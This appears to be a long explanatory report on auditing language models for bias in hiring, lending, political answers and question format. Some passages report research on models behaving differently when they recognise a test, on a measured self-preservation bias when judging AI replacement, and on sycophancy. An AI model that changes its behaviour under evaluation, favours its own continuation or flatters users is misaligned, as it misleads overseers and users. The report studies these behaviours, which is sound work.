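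A small advantage in ratings remains plausible. In lending it was 0.045 points, with an interval of 0.016 to 0.074. Chance would produce a result that far from zero about once in 400 tests, but among 36 comparisons, a single result has to be rarer than once in 720 to be statistically significant. The advantage may also depend on the models' settings. When Vohra and Ravikiran reran the hiring ratings for two models with reasoning on, the advantage fell from 0.075 to 0.009 points.

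Also, their main test concerned Black applicants in hiring, whereas Lukk's reversal concerned Asian claimants. The hiring comparison for Asian applicants, a closer match, showed no reversal either, but its interval of −0.29 to +0.24 standard deviations does not rule one out.

The order of the applications had at least as much influence as race or gender. Listing a candidate first raised their ranking by 0.11 positions, or about one place in every nine bundles. That is 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest demographic effect in the rankings, though the data can't establish which effect is really larger.

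### When to believe a finding of no difference

To check that their analysis could find a gap, Vohra and Ravikiran added artificial disparities of known size to the triage rankings. The analysis estimated a disparity of 0.50 as 0.48 and one of 0.25 as 0.19, but it could not distinguish disparities of 0.10 and 0.05 from zero. This check shows that the statistics work for larger gaps, but the study did not measure whether the models connected the names with a race.

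They also reported detection floors, the smallest gaps each test could reliably reveal. The floor was 0.064 points for the hiring ratings and about half a percentage point for the yes-or-no decisions. The rankings were much less precise, with floors of 0.251 positions in hiring, 0.132 in lending and 0.232 in triage. All three could easily have missed a penalty of 0.067 positions, the size Lukk found. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore added 600 hiring bundles to the original 150, which lowered the floor for hiring rankings to 0.074.

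An equivalence test, like the one in the pain study, can then put a limit on any remaining gap. At the 5% level, a gap passes the test if its 90% interval lies entirely inside the margins. In the enlarged hiring sample, the estimated gap was 0.008 positions with a standard error of 0.027, so the interval is

**0.008 ± 1.645 × 0.027 = −0.036 to +0.052.**

The interval extends at most 0.052 from zero, which is within the margin of 0.067, so the data rule out a hiring gap as large as Lukk's in either direction. For the hiring ratings, the interval extends up to 0.084 points from zero, much closer to the margin of 0.090. The question remains open for the lending and triage rankings because Vohra and Ravikiran did not enlarge those samples.

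An ordinary significance test has the opposite weakness in very large samples. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) explains that with more than 11,000 pairs, even an effect too small to matter will differ significantly from zero. An equivalence test avoids this problem, but what its result means depends on the margin. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) warns that a margin calculated from the data only rules out effects larger than the margin, and does not establish that smaller ones are negligible. Vohra and Ravikiran fixed their margins beforehand, but based them on Lukk's results rather than on a judgement about how large a gap would harm applicants. They also decided to enlarge the hiring sample after seeing the first estimate.

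These results limit how far the reversal in hiring extends, but they don't explain why Lukk found one. When Vohra and Ravikiran gave his original appeals to their five models, both of his effects reappeared in the same direction, although neither was statistically clear, so something about the appeals may matter. Their own rankings also allowed ties, which may hide preferences that a strict ranking would show. The short profiles are another limitation, since Karvonen and Marks found larger gaps when prompts contained realistic context.

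### Do models recognise a bias test, and does it change their answers?

Lukk's division of the $10,000 raised the possibility that models behave better when a test is obvious. When appeals differed only in the claimants' names, the typical model always split the money equally. In disguised bundles, it split the money equally in only 2% of the comparisons by race, and the average racial gap rose from $36 to $121. Part of that increase may be noise, because Lukk averaged the size of each model's gap regardless of its direction. Random variation raises that average, and equal splitting removes the variation.

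Equal shares are also the right answer when the appeals are identical. Lukk argues that the behaviour is specific to race and gender, because models rarely split the money equally when only the cause of the hardship differed. But the cause of a hardship can be a reason to give more or less. Vohra and Ravikiran used a better control by varying only a hobby or neighbourhood. Their models tied all the candidates in every such bundle, as they did when only race differed. The ties therefore do not show that the models were hiding a racial preference.

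To measure recognition, Vohra and Ravikiran showed each model one of its earlier requests in a new session and asked what the request was for. When the models chose from five possible purposes, they identified 100% of the transparent racial comparisons and 70% of the disguised bundles as fairness tests. When they answered in their own words, the figures were 89% and 2%. The list of options had apparently suggested the answer, because the models also chose "fairness test" for 74% of bundles in which all the names came from one group. The 70% is therefore poor evidence of recognition.

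The 2% may be too low, however. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) found that the activations of every model studied contained information about whether a prompt was a test. A model's activations may contain that information without the model mentioning it.

The most direct evidence that such information can change an answer comes from a bias unrelated to race or gender. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user promised to donate to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold, and many models shifted their estimates to that side. When the researchers added a sentence saying that the prompt was part of an evaluation, the bias almost vanished in Claude Opus 4.7 and changed direction in Gemini 3.1 Pro.

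Experiments on demographic bias suggest the same thing but are harder to interpret. *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* (Gao and Kreiss, 2025) tested which pronoun six open models linked with physical features such as long hair. Prompts that resembled a gender-bias test made "they" more likely and "he" less likely. But some of those prompts also changed the question by asking for a "gendered pronoun".

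In *Moral Safety in LLMs*, Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov (2026) gave models everyday moral dilemmas and either stated a person's race and gender or made the model work them out from a logic puzzle. With the puzzle, decisions went against the person's interests 4.4 percentage points more often and in the person's favour only 0.9 points more often. The difference persisted when the models solved the puzzle correctly, but GPT-4o and two other models moved in the opposite direction. A hard puzzle may also itself affect the decision that follows.

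There is also evidence against the idea that models hide bias when they recognise a test. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) measured how often models favoured their own survival when judging whether to replace an AI system. In one Qwen model, suppressing the internal signal for being tested lowered the rate from 33.2% to 22.4%. If recognition had been hiding bias, the rate should have risen. Strengthening the signal also lowered the rate, so the intervention may just have disturbed the model. None of these experiments varied recognition alone in a hiring or lending decision, so we don't know how much bias it conceals in those decisions.

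### A reversal caused by unequal samples

In Vohra and Ravikiran's hiring comparison, the Black names were on weaker applications, which made a reworded instruction look as if it had created a clear penalty for Black applicants. With the new wording, the rating gap became −0.32 points, and the raw averages were 3.01 for Black names and 3.43 for White names. The same applications had already averaged 2.96 and 3.39 under the original instruction, so the new wording had raised both groups' ratings by about the same amount.

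The cause was the schedule that matched names to applications. Suppose a program pairs 12 applications with 40 names by moving down both lists one place at a time, returning to the start of each list when it reaches the end. Because 12 and 40 are both divisible by 4, each application is paired with only 10 of the 40 names. Some applications can then get more Black names than others, even though the program uses every name equally often.

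When Vohra and Ravikiran compared the two instructions on the same applications, the effect of the wording on the racial gap shrank to −0.01 points. They then repeated the experiment with equal numbers from each group on every application and found an effect of +0.01 points. The main part of the study avoided the problem because it combined every application with every name.

### What a sound audit needs

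The false reversal shows why an auditor should compare the quality of the applications assigned to each group before comparing the decisions, and repeat that check for every subset of the data. The auditor also needs to use several names per group, as Young and Matthews recommend, because a single name may have associations of its own.

A sound audit also includes comparisons with nothing to find. In *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*, Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026) applied nine fairness measures to a system that matches résumés to jobs. One measure gave a borderline warning even for the neutral résumés, to which they had added no sign of any group. Most of the team works for ManpowerGroup, a staffing company with an interest in how such tools perform, but the warning is useful because it shows how easily the measure raises a false alarm. The opposite check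 is to plant a disparity and see whether the analysis finds it.

Auditors can often improve an estimate by varying the wording and task instead of asking more questions. When Gan and colleagues asked each model 200 questions from their stereotype test, using one wording for all 200 gave a typical error of 10.63 percentage points, while spreading them at random over many wordings and tasks gave 1.86. They measured the error against the average of those same wordings and tasks, which favours the broader sample, but the advantage is large.

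Before sending the first request, auditors should record the main comparison and the largest gap they would count as negligible. Their report should state the smallest gap the audit could detect in each format. If an employer uses a model to rank applicants, the audit has to test rankings, with the employer's instructions and settings and the same kind of documents.

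## Do models favour some political views, countries or governments?

American readers perceive most leading models as leaning left, and several models, when asked, are much less likely to write criticism of repressive governments than of democratic ones. The size of the slant researchers find depends on how they measure it. A hiring audit can use résumés that are identical except for the name, but political positions differ in substance, so a model's different answers about them may be justified. Every measure of political slant therefore assumes something about what a neutral model would do.

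### Political questionnaires

The simplest method is to give a model a questionnaire written for people. The best known is the Political Compass. Respondents rate how strongly they agree with 62 statements and receive an economic score, from left to right, and a social score, from libertarian to authoritarian, each between −10 and +10. Studies that use the test have repeatedly placed language models on the libertarian left. These studies assume that a model's choice between fixed options predicts what it writes for users, and that a score of zero on both scales is neutral.

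A model's score on a single run of a political questionnaire reflects both its leaning and the questionnaire's format. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) gave eight small and medium-sized open models 300 versions of one such questionnaire, which differed in their instructions, answer format, order of options and language (14 languages in total). Most models leaned towards the libertarian left on average, but the instructions, language and answer format all significantly affected the scores. Asking a model to reason in its own words before choosing an option also changed them.

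The website's scoring formula is secret, so Debevc and colleagues reconstructed it by submitting 372 random sets of answers. Eighteen statements affect the economic score, 43 affect the social score and one affects neither. Each scale spans 20 points, so one economic answer can move the economic score by an average of 1.11 points (20/18), and one social answer can move the social score by an average of 0.47 (20/43). When answers are random, the economic score has a standard deviation of about 2 points.

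A score near the centre is also ambiguous. If researchers shuffle the options, a model that answers at random or always picks the first option will average zero on both scales. The smallest models in the study scored near the centre, but Debevc and colleagues warn against reading this as moderation, because those models may have barely responded to the content of the statements.

### Paired requests from opposing sides

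Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) adapts the paired test to politics. Anthropic, which develops Claude, sent six models 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, most of them from US politics. Each pair approached the same issue from opposing sides, such as Democratic and Republican views on healthcare. A grading model judged whether the two answers were equally thorough, engaged and well supported. Three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would get a low score.

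In Anthropic's test of even-handedness, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 Maverick 66%. Anthropic measured two other signs of bias separately. Llama 4 refused most often, in 9% of cases, and Claude Opus 4.1 mentioned opposing arguments most often, in 46% of its answers.

Anthropic has an interest in these results. It trains Claude to be even-handed, it chose the criteria, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the main grader. However, two competitors scored slightly higher than Claude, and Anthropic published its questions and grading instructions. When GPT-5 graded a sample of the answers, it agreed with Claude on 92% of the even-handedness judgements, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed on 85%.

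A bigger problem for the ranking is that the models ran with different settings. Claude, Grok and Llama ran with their system prompts, and Claude's included an instruction to be even-handed, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without one. The method also assumes that both requests in a pair deserve equally good help, and it doesn't check whether either answer is true.

### Scores for bias in realistic chats

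OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) criticises multiple-choice tests such as the Political Compass for covering only a narrow part of everyday use. The company, which makes ChatGPT, wrote about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five questions per topic that ranged from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative wording. It scored each answer separately on five kinds of bias:

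- dismissing the user's political view
- amplifying the user's political view
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one legitimate perspective more fully than others
- refusing a political question without a valid reason.

The older models o3 and GPT-4o had worst-case bias scores of 0.138 and 0.107 on a scale from 0 to 1, where lower is better. GPT-5 scored about 30% lower than the earlier models. The models stayed close to OpenAI's standard when the question was neutral or slightly slanted, and showed moderate bias when it was emotionally charged. Charged liberal questions shifted the answers more than charged conservative questions did.

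OpenAI tested only its own models, with GPT-5 as the grader and its own written rules as the standard of objectivity. Even the ideal answers the company wrote as examples did not score zero for bias. The test can therefore show whether a new OpenAI model follows those rules better than an old one, but not whether ChatGPT is more balanced than its rivals.

OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT answers show signs of political bias. That figure includes answers on every subject, such as recipes and software. If one answer in 100 concerned politics, 0.01% of all answers would be 1% of the political ones. The evaluation excluded answers that use web search.

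### What readers perceive

Another approach is to ask readers which answers are slanted. In one survey, 10,007 Americans compared answers from 24 models on 30 political topics, making about 180,000 judgements. Respondents, including many Democrats, perceived nearly all the models as leaning significantly to the left. They rated one widely used model as left-leaning on 24 of the 30 topics. When researchers instructed models to be more neutral, readers perceived less slant and, on average, became more interested in using the model.

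The survey rests on the assumption that slant is whatever readers perceive as slant. Language models in the survey were poor at predicting whether people would find another model's answer biased. Both companies use a language model to grade their tests, so the tests may miss slant that an ordinary reader would notice.

### How a model can pass one test and fail another

Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, scored tone and helpfulness separately, because two essays can be equally long and helpful while only one is full of caveats. They chose 50 pairs of topics that play similar roles on the American left and right, such as Obama and Reagan, and asked models to argue for and against each topic.

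To assess tone, a judge compared the two answers in each pair using a list of 38 techniques, such as selective scepticism and loaded wording. In one example, GPT-5.5 criticised Christianity under ten headings. When asked to do the same for Islam, it refused to make "a blanket attack" and instead criticised particular laws and extremist movements. Phan and colleagues also ran Anthropic's even-handedness questions on some of the models.

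| Model | Balance of tone | Helpfulness | Even-handedness (Anthropic's questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4% | 87.6% | not reported |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% | 91% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% | 90% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 33.2% | 78.8% | 82% |
| Grok 4.3 | 25.2% | 71.5% | 53% |
| Qwen3-14B | 20.9% | 51.6% | 82% |
| Qwen3-14B after consistency training | 61.5% | 95.1% | 98% |

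GPT-5.5's scores of 90%, which looks balanced, and 38.0%, which looks unbalanced, don't contradict each other because they are on different scales. The order of the models is more informative than the percentages. Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.3 rank in the same order for tone and for even-handedness. Qwen3-14B is an exception, as it matches DeepSeek V4 Pro on even-handedness but has the worst score for tone.

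Phan and colleagues call their second measure "Helpfulness Consistency", but it averages the helpfulness of individual answers without comparing the two sides. If an unhelpful answer counts as 0, a partly helpful one as 50 and a helpful one as 100, a model that fully helps the left and refuses the right would average 50, the same as a model that treats the sides equally by partly helping both.

The scores for balanced tone and helpfulness are still useful together, because a model can do well on one by doing badly on the other. It can keep a balanced tone by hedging every answer, which won't help anyone, or be helpful by arguing for whatever the user wants, which makes each answer one-sided. When Phan and colleagues gave Claude models Anthropic's public instructions on even-handedness, tone became more balanced and helpfulness fell by about as much.

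These results need some caution. The tone score measures how much the answers differ but not which side benefits, so a low score does not mean a model leans left. GPT-5.5 judged the answers for all the published scores, including its own, although the ranking held with other judges. The researchers, most of whom work at the Center for AI Safety, were also promoting their own training method, which used about 1,000 training questions and produced the best scores in the table.

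### What should "neutral" mean?

Much of the disagreement between these tests comes from different ideas of neutrality. In Anthropic's test, neutrality means treating opposing sides equally. An auditor can test this without deciding who is right, which suits disputes about values, such as abortion or the size of the state. But one side sometimes has better arguments. If one user asks for evidence that vaccines cause autism and another asks for evidence that they do not, two equally persuasive answers would mislead the first user. The auditor also has to decide which topics are comparable. Obama and Reagan had different records in office, so honest accounts of them may differ in tone.

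If neutrality means following the evidence, a model should answer factual questions accurately even when the answer helps one party. Most people want this from a factual answer, and an auditor can often check it. But evidence cannot settle how much liberty to give up for safety, and experts may disagree about what the evidence shows. A model trained to be truthful can also look partisan. Fulay and colleagues (2024), cited by Phan and colleagues, found that such training made models lean further left. The facts in question may have favoured the left, or the material used to define truth may itself have been slanted.

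One advantage of measuring perceived fairness is that no company or expert has to decide what counts as neutral. The survey result is hard to dismiss as a partisan complaint, because many Democrats also saw a left-wing slant. But readers can mistake an unwelcome fact for bias, and Americans and Germans may disagree about where the centre is. A developer could also improve its ratings by making answers vaguer. The neutrality instruction in the survey apparently worked by getting models to use more ambivalent words.

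Phan and colleagues trained their model towards the midpoint between left and right, but acknowledge that this isn't necessarily the consensus position. They suggest that developers could instead aim for the views of a citizens' assembly, a small group of randomly selected people who deliberate on policy.

The best standard for judging political bias depends on the request. Answers to factual questions should agree with the evidence. When asked to argue for or against a contested policy, a model should treat both sides equally. Readers can then check the wording for slant that both standards miss. A single score for all political questions doesn't show which standard a model failed.

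### Reluctance to criticise repressive governments

Political slant also affects how models treat governments. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) tested ten models from six companies. The Board is an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, and one of the models was Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. The test covered five places that actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that do not (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States). The researchers named four targets in each place, such as the head of state or the government. They sent each model seven requests about each target, repeated each request five times, and got 13,524 usable answers in total.

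Two of the requests asked for criticism, in the form of a protest flyer and a satirical limerick. On average, the models refused 14% of these when the target was in one of the freer places and 34% when it was in one of the restrictive ones, but the rates differed greatly between models. Each model received about 200 such requests for each group of places.

| Model | Refusals, freer places | Refusals, restrictive places |
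|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

The reasons models gave for refusing were often inconsistent with their behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused all five requests for a flyer against Xi Jinping, once saying that it could not write criticism of "any other political leader" for use in a protest. But it wrote all five flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles. Gemini 3 Pro often cited Thailand's law against insulting the king, although the requests came from Australia through servers mainly in the United States.

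All the restrictive places had higher refusal rates than all the freer ones, except that Taiwan ranked fifth, above one restrictive place. With only ten places, this pattern could be a coincidence. Of the 252 ways to choose five places out of ten, only two separate the groups at least this well, so if refusals had nothing to do with the classification, a result this clear would occur about 0.8% of the time.

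Chance is an unlikely explanation, but this does not show that the laws caused the refusals. The restrictive places differ from the others in many ways, including the risk to protesters, which the models often mentioned. The Board says it cannot determine the cause from the answers alone. The Board tested the models through a programming interface, in English and with the cloud providers' extra filters switched off, so users of the chat products may see different refusal rates.

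A model can also refuse to criticise a government without supporting it. When the Board asked for a yes-or-no opinion, the models refused equally often (41%) for places with freer governments and places with restrictive ones. When they did answer, they were more likely to recommend supporting the freer governments. Llama 4 Maverick refused many requests to criticise restrictive governments, but whenever it gave an opinion on whether to support one, it said no. However, the models were less likely to recommend joining a protest against a restrictive government, usually because of the danger.

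### The language of the question

The Board asked every question in English. *Bias in the East, Bias in the West* (Lim and Röttger, 2026) tested four models with the same prompts in English and Chinese. It took 30 issues about the United States and 30 about China from news reports and inserted them into 100 writing requests, such as a letter to a boss or an outline for a report. It framed each issue in three ways, giving 36,000 prompts per model across the two languages. Another model classified each response as favourable, neutral, unfavourable or a refusal. The table shows the results for issues about China.

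| Model | Favourable, English | Favourable, Chinese | Unfavourable, English | Unfavourable, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (US) | 11.2% | 31.3% | 33.4% | 17.9% |
| Llama-3.3 (US) | 11.9% | 22.0% | 39.7% | 32.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (China) | 16.1% | 38.0% | 34.1% | 14.8% |
| Qwen-3 (China) | 12.8% | 39.0% | 27.1% | 10.8% |

All four models, including the two American ones, wrote more favourably about China in Chinese than in English. A test in English alone would have made DeepSeek look about as critical of China as GPT-4o-mini. On issues about the United States, the model's country of origin mattered more. Switching from English to Chinese raised the share of unfavourable texts from about 19% to 30% for both Chinese models but lowered it slightly for the American ones.

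One explanation is that models learn from what governments publish. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, searched the Chinese part of a large public training dataset for text that closely matched articles scripted or selected by the Chinese state. They found matches in 1.64% of documents overall and in up to 24% of those that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so blocking those sites would leave most of them in the dataset.

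Waight and colleagues tested whether such text could change a model's answers by training Llama 2 13B, an older open model, on additional Chinese documents. After training on 6,400 state-scripted articles, the model answered questions about China in Chinese more favourably than the original did almost 80% of the time. Other Chinese news and ordinary web text had weaker effects. When GPT-3.5, a commercial model, was asked questions about China, human judges found the answer to the Chinese version of a question more favourable to China's government 75.3% of the time. For other questions, the figure was about 50%, as expected by chance.

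ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026) reports that ChatGPT said in English that China is not generally considered a democracy, but said in Chinese that whether it is one depends on the definition. The researchers found no evidence that governments had deliberately tried to influence chatbots.

The pattern extends beyond China. Across 37 countries whose main language is spoken mostly within their borders, models tended to describe the governments of those with less press freedom more favourably in the local language than in English. This is a correlation, and the commercial models in the study are now old. Messing, a co-author, later found that newer models complete memorised phrases from Chinese state media substantially more often. This suggests that the text is still in the training data, but it doesn't show how much the text affects the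 newer models' opinions.

### Swapping the countries in a conflict

A model could criticise one country more than another because that country has behaved worse. Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues (2026) removed this explanation as far as possible in *Poli-Bias* by inventing the events. With help from researchers in international law, they wrote 61 scenarios in which one country violates international law in its treatment of another. They swapped the aggressor and the victim, leaving every other word the same. Seven open-weight models classified the act under international law, rated its severity, or defended one of the two countries.

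Another model, Claude Opus 4.5, judged how differently each model had treated the two versions. It scored differences in wording, severity, depth of argument, legal standards and responsibility at up to three points each, for a maximum of 15. The main test used countries in conflict or political tension, such as Russia and Ukraine or China and the United States. The controls were fictional countries and countries without a recent conflict, such as France and Germany.

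The controls are needed because two long answers always differ somewhat. Qwen3.5-122B had the highest score for countries in conflict or tension, 4.96, but it also scored about 2.85 on the controls. More than half of its score therefore reflects ordinary inconsistency, and only about 2.11 points can be attributed to the countries. All seven models treated rival countries less evenly than the controls, and Gemma-4-31B had the smallest difference, 0.50 points.

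These scores show unequal treatment but not which countries benefited. For some models, much of the difference came from refusing the task or disputing the facts for only one of the two countries. A model trained on text about a real war may treat one version of a scenario as less plausible than the other. That can leave a user with a worse answer, but it isn't necessarily favouritism.

### Changes made by developers

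A developer can also change a model's political answers from one day to the next. Waight and colleagues cite xAI's acknowledgement that a change to Grok's response software had steered the chatbot towards a specific political topic. Lim and Röttger mention that DeepSeek's chatbot at first answered questions about Tiananmen Square candidly and later refused them. The DeepSeek example doesn't show who ordered the change or how the developer made it.

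Anthropic updates its system prompt to make Claude more politically balanced and says the prompt can make a substantial difference. The prompt applies to Anthropic's own chat products. Companies that use Claude through the API can configure it to reflect their own values, within Anthropic's usage policy. A test of the Claude app therefore does not show the political slant of another company's product that uses the same model.

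Results can also go out of date quickly. Grok 4 scored 96% on Anthropic's test in November 2025, but Grok 4.3 scored 53% when Phan and colleagues used the same questions in 2026. Different settings may explain some of the drop, but a buyer who relied on the older result could be badly misled.

### The US purchasing rule

The US government now requires the language models it buys to be politically neutral. In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. A memorandum from the White House budget office (OMB), *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), explains how agencies must apply the order. It sets two principles. "Truth-seeking" means that models must answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means that they must be nonpartisan and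 must not manipulate answers in favour of an ideology.

Since 11 December 2025, every new federal request or order for a language model has had to include contract terms on these principles. At a minimum, agencies must ask the seller for:

- an acceptable use policy
- a document describing the model, the system or the training data
- resources that help users operate the model properly
- a way for users to report answers that violate the principles.

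Under the memorandum, an agency can also ask for system prompts and the results of bias tests, such as tests that use pairs of prompts on political topics. If a seller refuses to correct a violation, the agency can terminate the contract. The rule encourages but does not require agencies to apply the principles to national security systems. It expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

Agencies have continued to add detail. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for other agencies, wrote contract language for AI. Several technology companies, among them Microsoft, Nvidia and Palantir, objected to parts of a draft, including its "unbiased AI principles" (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). The final version includes some changes requested by industry and took effect on 19 October (Robles, 2026, *GSA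 memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*). Four days later, the Pentagon issued its own guidance on the two principles (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*).

The OMB memorandum sets no passing score and requires no particular test, so a seller could present GPT-5.5's 90% score for even-handedness and leave out its 38.0% score for tone. The two principles can also conflict, because an accurate answer to a factual question may help one party.

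Another reason the neutrality principle is hard to enforce is that it covers only intentional judgments. Under it, developers "shall not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. Comparing answers can reveal a slant, but not whether the developer intended it. An agency would need the system prompt, the training instructions or other company records to establish intent. The memorandum allows agencies to request some of this information but does not require it.

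## Does the form of a question bias the answer?

Language models often favour the option listed first, the longer of two answers, the user's own opinion, the policy already in force, and text written by an AI. These preferences can distort answers on any subject, as well as audits, because many auditors use a language model to grade the answers.

### First or second in the list

In *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, Rozado (2026) asked 22 models to choose the better of two candidates for a job. Language models had written the CVs and the 700 job descriptions, which covered 70 professions. One CV in each pair carried a man's name and the other a woman's, and each model judged the pair twice, with the names swapped the second time. In 30,690 valid decisions, the models chose the woman 56.9% of the time and the first-listed candidate 63.5% of the time. All 22 models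 favoured women, and 21 favoured the first-listed candidate.

The gender gap nearly disappeared when the models scored each CV alone from 1 to 10. Women's average advantage was only 0.09 standard deviations, and no single model showed a significant difference. The CVs in each pair were about equally good, and a clear difference in qualifications might well outweigh the slight preference that appears when a model must choose one. The models are also fairly old, and Vohra and Ravikiran found a smaller advantage for first-listed candidates in newer ones.

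To separate a preference for a position from a preference for a candidate, an auditor can ask for every comparison in both orders. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model compares 100 pairs, each made up of a woman and an equally qualified man. It chooses the woman in 70 pairs when she is listed first and in 44 when she is listed second. Let c be the preference for women and p the preference for first place, both in percentage points above an even 50%. Then

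**70 = 50 + c + p and 44 = 50 + c − p.**

Adding the two equations gives c = 7, and subtracting them gives p = 13. An auditor who always listed the woman first would report that the model chose women 70% of the time, while one who always listed the man first would report that it chose men 56% of the time.

The totals don't show how many individual decisions depended on the order. The following results, also invented, would produce them.

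| Choice across the two orders | Pairs |
|---|---|
| The woman both times | 40 |
| The man both times | 26 |
| Whoever was first both times | 30 |
| Whoever was second both times | 4 |

The winner changed with the order in 34 of the 100 pairs. Averaging the two orders gives a fair estimate of the preference for women, but an employer who asks only once would get a different winner in those 34 pairs if the CVs were in the other order. Some of the changes may be noise, which the auditor can measure by repeating the question with the CVs in the same order.

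When a model compares two texts, the position it favours can depend on the layout of the prompt. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four models choose between summaries of 200 science articles from the Guardian. In seven of eight combinations of model and layout, the model tended to favour the summary next to the article. This was the first summary when the article came before both summaries, and the second when the article came after them.

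A model's position bias also depends on the task. When Claude Haiku 4.5 compared summaries in *BayesJudge* (2026), swapping the order affected its verdict on 908 pairs. In 794 of those it chose whichever summary came second, and in only one did it choose whichever came first. Yet when the same model compared chatbot answers in *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026), it departed from an even split between positions by only 4.1 points. An auditor therefore can't measure a model's position bias once and subtract it from later results.

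### Longer answers

In the first round of the Guardian experiment, the longer summary won about 74% of the comparisons that had a winner, although the winner was only 13 or 14 words longer on average. Zarei and colleagues then had the summarising models revise each summary until it was about a tenth as long as the article. After that, the longer summary won about 57% of the time. Some of the original preference may have been justified, since a longer summary can include more facts.

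Norman and colleagues found almost no such preference in 21 models that compared chatbot answers. The correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011 for every model, compared with about 0.25 for the uncontrolled summaries. Norman and colleagues suggest that models have become less sensitive to length over the past two generations. But both studies included GPT-4o-mini and GPT-oss-120b, so the type of text or the grading instructions probably explain much of the difference.

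### The user's own opinion

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy or of the judgement it would otherwise give. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) had seven models first judge a situation independently and then reply to the user involved. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 had independently found the user in the wrong, it changed its verdict in the user's favour in 27.7% of replies, the lowest rate of the seven models. It never changed a verdict against the user, though random inconsistency would sometimes have produced such a change.

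Sycophancy also affects questions of fact. Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, put 42,000 questions with checkable answers to 14 models and expressed the user's opinion in 21 ways. Every model was susceptible. Stating the opinion confidently had a strong effect, but claiming expertise made little difference. Larger models were better at resisting wrong opinions but no better at recovering from their own errors.

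Many studies measure sycophancy by counting changed answers. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) argues that this count mixes the effect of the user's claim with the model's confidence in its first answer. Suppose a user's objection lowers the probability of the correct answer by 20 points in two models. In one, the probability falls from 60% to 40% and the model switches to the only alternative, while in the other it falls from 95% to 75% and the model keeps its answer. The count would record only the first model as sycophantic, even though the objection lowered the probability by the same amount in both.

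In political tests, a model that is agreeing with the user can look politically slanted. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) separates the two by presenting each of 38 topics from a neutral user, one who agrees with a position and one who disagrees. The opinion is the model's own if its verdict is the same for all three users, and sycophantic if the verdict follows the user. Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann (2026) found in *Disentangling interaction and bias effects in opinion dynamics of large language models* that models can also lean towards agreeing with whatever statement the prompt contains. A questionnaire should therefore include each statement and its opposite.

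### Existing policies and new ones

Wynes, Shah and Milardović tested whether chatbots judge a policy differently when it is already in force (*Large language models exhibit status quo bias in climate-relevant advice*, 2026). ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026), a news report on the study, describes one pair of prompts. In the first, a user who works in politics asks about a proposed rule that would stop wind turbines while birds migrate. The rule would reduce the turbines' emissions savings by 1%, and the chatbot advises against it. In the second, the rule is already in force and the user asks about repealing it, but the same chatbot advises keeping it.

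The researchers wrote 24 such scenarios, which set climate goals against animal welfare, biodiversity, consumer freedom or equality. They varied the size of the trade-off from 1% to 100%, described each plan once as new and once as existing, and collected 28,800 answers from six chatbots. The chatbots backed the plan about 70% of the time when it already existed and about 34% when it was new. According to *AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change* (2026), published by the researchers' own university, the University of Waterloo, the bias was most obvious in policymaking. Advice on recipes and home heating showed no clear sign of it.

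ScholarPeer also reports that the odds of support were 7.5 times higher for existing plans. The overall percentages give a lower figure:

**(70/30) / (34/66) ≈ 4.5.**

The two results can both be right, because odds ratios are usually larger when a statistical model compares like with like (here, the same scenario at the same trade-off) than when it pools all the data.

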